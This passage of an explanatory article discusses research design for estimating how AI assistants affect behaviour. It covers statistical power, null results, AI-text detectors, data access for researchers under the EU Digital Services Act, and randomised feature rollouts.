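Suppose *s* is 1 percentage point, and a researcher compares 10 regions that have the assistant with 10 that don't. Even with a perfect record of everyone's opinion, the smallest detectable effect of access is about 1.25 points. With a first stage of 6 points, this corresponds to an effect of use of 21 points, so the study could barely detect open persuasion. Detecting covert persuasion would take more than 4,000 regions in each group.

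Comparing just two countries is much less sensitive. The smallest detectable effect of access would be about 4 points, which corresponds to an effect of use of 66 points. The researcher would also have to estimate *s* from other countries or earlier years, because data from two countries isn't enough to tell how much of the gap between them is ordinary drift.

### What a null result rules out

A study can find no significant effect because the effect is small or because the study had little chance of detecting it. Suppose an event reaches people individually, and a study with 77,000 people per group estimates the effect of access at zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +0.5 points. If access raised use by only 6 points (the first stage), the interval for the effect of use runs from about −8 to +8 points. That interval excludes an effect as large as that of open persuasion, but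 it includes effects of 1 point or even 8. Researchers should therefore report both intervals.

Dividing in this way treats the first stage as known exactly. When it is uncertain, economists can use the Anderson–Rubin test. They take a possible effect of use, subtract it from the outcomes of people who used the assistant, and check whether the remaining outcomes still differ between people with and without access. The confidence interval contains every effect for which they find no significant difference. If they can't tell from the data whether access changed use, the interval is unlimited, as it should be, because the study provides no information about how large the effect of use could be.

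*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* includes a well-reported null result. About four and a half months after conversations about giving to charity, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The estimated difference between them was 1.4 points in AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to +5.0, so a reader can see that AI might still have led by several points.

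A study with low power can be even more misleading when its result is significant. If the true effect of use in the example is 1 point, the study has about a 6% chance of a significant result. To be significant, the estimated effect of access would have to be more than 0.5 points in either direction, which is over eight times the true effect of 0.06 points. About a quarter of the significant results would have the wrong sign. The 50% fall in software releases during Italy's ban could be exaggerated in this way.

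### Who holds the data?

A researcher needs to know when people got access, how much they used the assistant and what they did outside the chat. Usually no single organisation has all three:

| What the researcher needs | Who has it | What outsiders often use instead |
|---|---|---|
| The date each place or account got access | The AI company | Announcements and news reports |
| Each person's use | The AI company, and sometimes an employer | Surveys, browsing records and software that detects AI-written text |
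| Behaviour outside the chat | Employers, schools, hospitals, banks, statistical agencies and websites such as GitHub | Surveys and public posts |

Chat logs show what an assistant recommended but not whether the person did it. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a trial with about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The researchers therefore had to look at planned and actual spending, and they found that the advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected both.

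A researcher can estimate the effect of access on behaviour from one dataset and its effect on use from another, even if the datasets cover different people, as long as both represent the same population. The researcher therefore doesn't need to see chats or identify users. Suppose official statistics show that people in regions with early access spend 0.3 fewer hours a week with friends, and the company's figures show that use rose by 20 percentage points more there. If the exclusion restriction holds, using the assistant reduces the time compliers spend with friends by 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 hours a week.

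That calculation requires figures on use by region and date, and companies publish few of them. Anthropic's Economic Index compares use of Claude between countries and between American states, but it is based on samples of conversations and doesn't show what share of people use an assistant. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives OpenAI's published figure for the EU as 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function. A single EU total can't show whether use rose faster in one country than in another.

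### Detecting AI use from text

Without company data, researchers often run people's writing through a detector. Let *f* be the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags and *d* the share of AI-written texts that it catches:

*share flagged = f + (d − f) × share written with AI*

If the detector's error rates are the same everywhere, the true first stage is the gap in flagged texts divided by d − f, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. In the Change.org study, the share of petitions flagged was 40 percentage points higher in countries with the drafting tool than in Australia, and the detector wrongly flagged about 9% of human-written petitions. If it caught every AI-written petition, the true gap in AI use was 40 ÷ 0.91 = 44 points. If it caught only 70%, the true gap was 40 ÷ 0.61 = 66 points, and the effect of using AI would be about 1.5 times the effect of access,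 compared with 2.5 times before the correction.

The correction fails if the error rates differ between the groups. People who read a lot of AI-written text may start to write like it. If this raised the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged from 9% to 12% where the assistant was available, the detector could overstate the increase in AI use by up to 3 percentage points. That error is small relative to a first stage of 44 points, but it is half of a first stage of 6 points. A detector also misses anyone who asks an assistant for advice and then writes the text alone.

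People's reports of how much they use AI can be wrong too, as account records in the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggest.

### What researchers can request under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, may give researchers some of the missing data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI must meet the category's extra obligations by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

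One obligation is to publish the number of users in each member state every six months. These figures could provide a first stage for a feature that reached some countries a year before others, but not for a four-week ban.

The Act also gives researchers two ways to get data. Article 40(12) covers data publicly accessible on the service, which won't help much with private chats. Article 40(4) lets approved researchers request internal data to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections, minors or mental well-being. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what they can request, including records of what individual users saw and did, and the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company compares versions of a feature, usually on randomly chosen users, before releasing it. Researchers would want records like those from OpenAI's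 test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

It is unclear whether these rights cover ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation applies to ChatGPT's retrieval of information, not its chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they expect many of these questions to be settled only over time, through the Commission's supervision.

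The restriction to systemic risks in the EU also rules out some studies. A researcher could probably justify studying loneliness as a risk to mental well-being, but would struggle to justify studying how fast programmers work. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, says researchers outside the EU can also apply, but only to study risks within it.

Researchers may also lack data on a comparison group. As of September 2026, the only designated search engines were Google, Bing and ChatGPT, so a researcher who wanted to compare ChatGPT's users with Claude's could not use the Act to get Claude's records. A researcher studying several services has to apply separately for each. OpenAI also can't supply data on behaviour it doesn't record, such as how often its users see their friends.

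Applications for ChatGPT's data will go to Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its guidance, *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, tells researchers to check first whether public data would be enough. Applicants must also show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, justify the data they want and explain how they will protect it. A company can't automatically refuse on commercial grounds, but the regulator may respond to its concerns by setting stricter conditions, such as requiring researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment.

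Approval has been slow. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, and Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that no researcher had yet obtained access. In September, Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) summarised a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, who said that regulators had still approved no applications and that companies' catalogues of their data were superficial. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes one team's attempt to get data from TikTok. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and learned almost four months later that it had failed five of the seven criteria.

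Researchers also need to ask for the right data. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch describes applying for Google's records in the first week. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read Google's AI summary. Those counts would be informative, but they couldn't show how many visits the summaries prevented, because Google decides which searches get one. If Google tested the summaries by showing them to a random group of users, the results could show how many visits were lost.

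### Randomising the order of a release

An AI company could provide much better evidence by randomising the order in which places get a new feature. This would take little extra effort, because companies already release many features in stages. The company could pair regions with similar past trends and toss a coin to decide which region in each pair gets the feature three months before the other. It would then publish the release dates and the number of people in each region who used the feature each week. Researchers could combine these figures with official statistics, and the company wouldn't have to share any conversations.

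With 200 regions in each group and a regional drift of 1 percentage point, researchers could detect an effect of access as small as about 0.28 points. If the feature raised use by 20 points, this would correspond to a 1.4-point effect of use, close to the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. Pairing regions that tend to drift together would let researchers detect even smaller effects.

Randomising accounts instead of regions would give more precise estimates of how the feature affects the people who have it. But it would miss many of its effects on other people, and outsiders couldn't match accounts to official statistics without personal data. A company could do both by randomising regions and then withholding the feature from a few random accounts in the regions that get it first.

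The main drawback is that some customers wait three months longer than necessary. The company would also have to avoid advertising that reached only the early regions, since it might itself change behaviour. The company may also be reluctant because the results could show that its product does harm.

A company that won't randomise could still publish when each region got a feature and explain how it chose the order. Researchers then wouldn't have to ask its employees, as they had to for the Change.org study.
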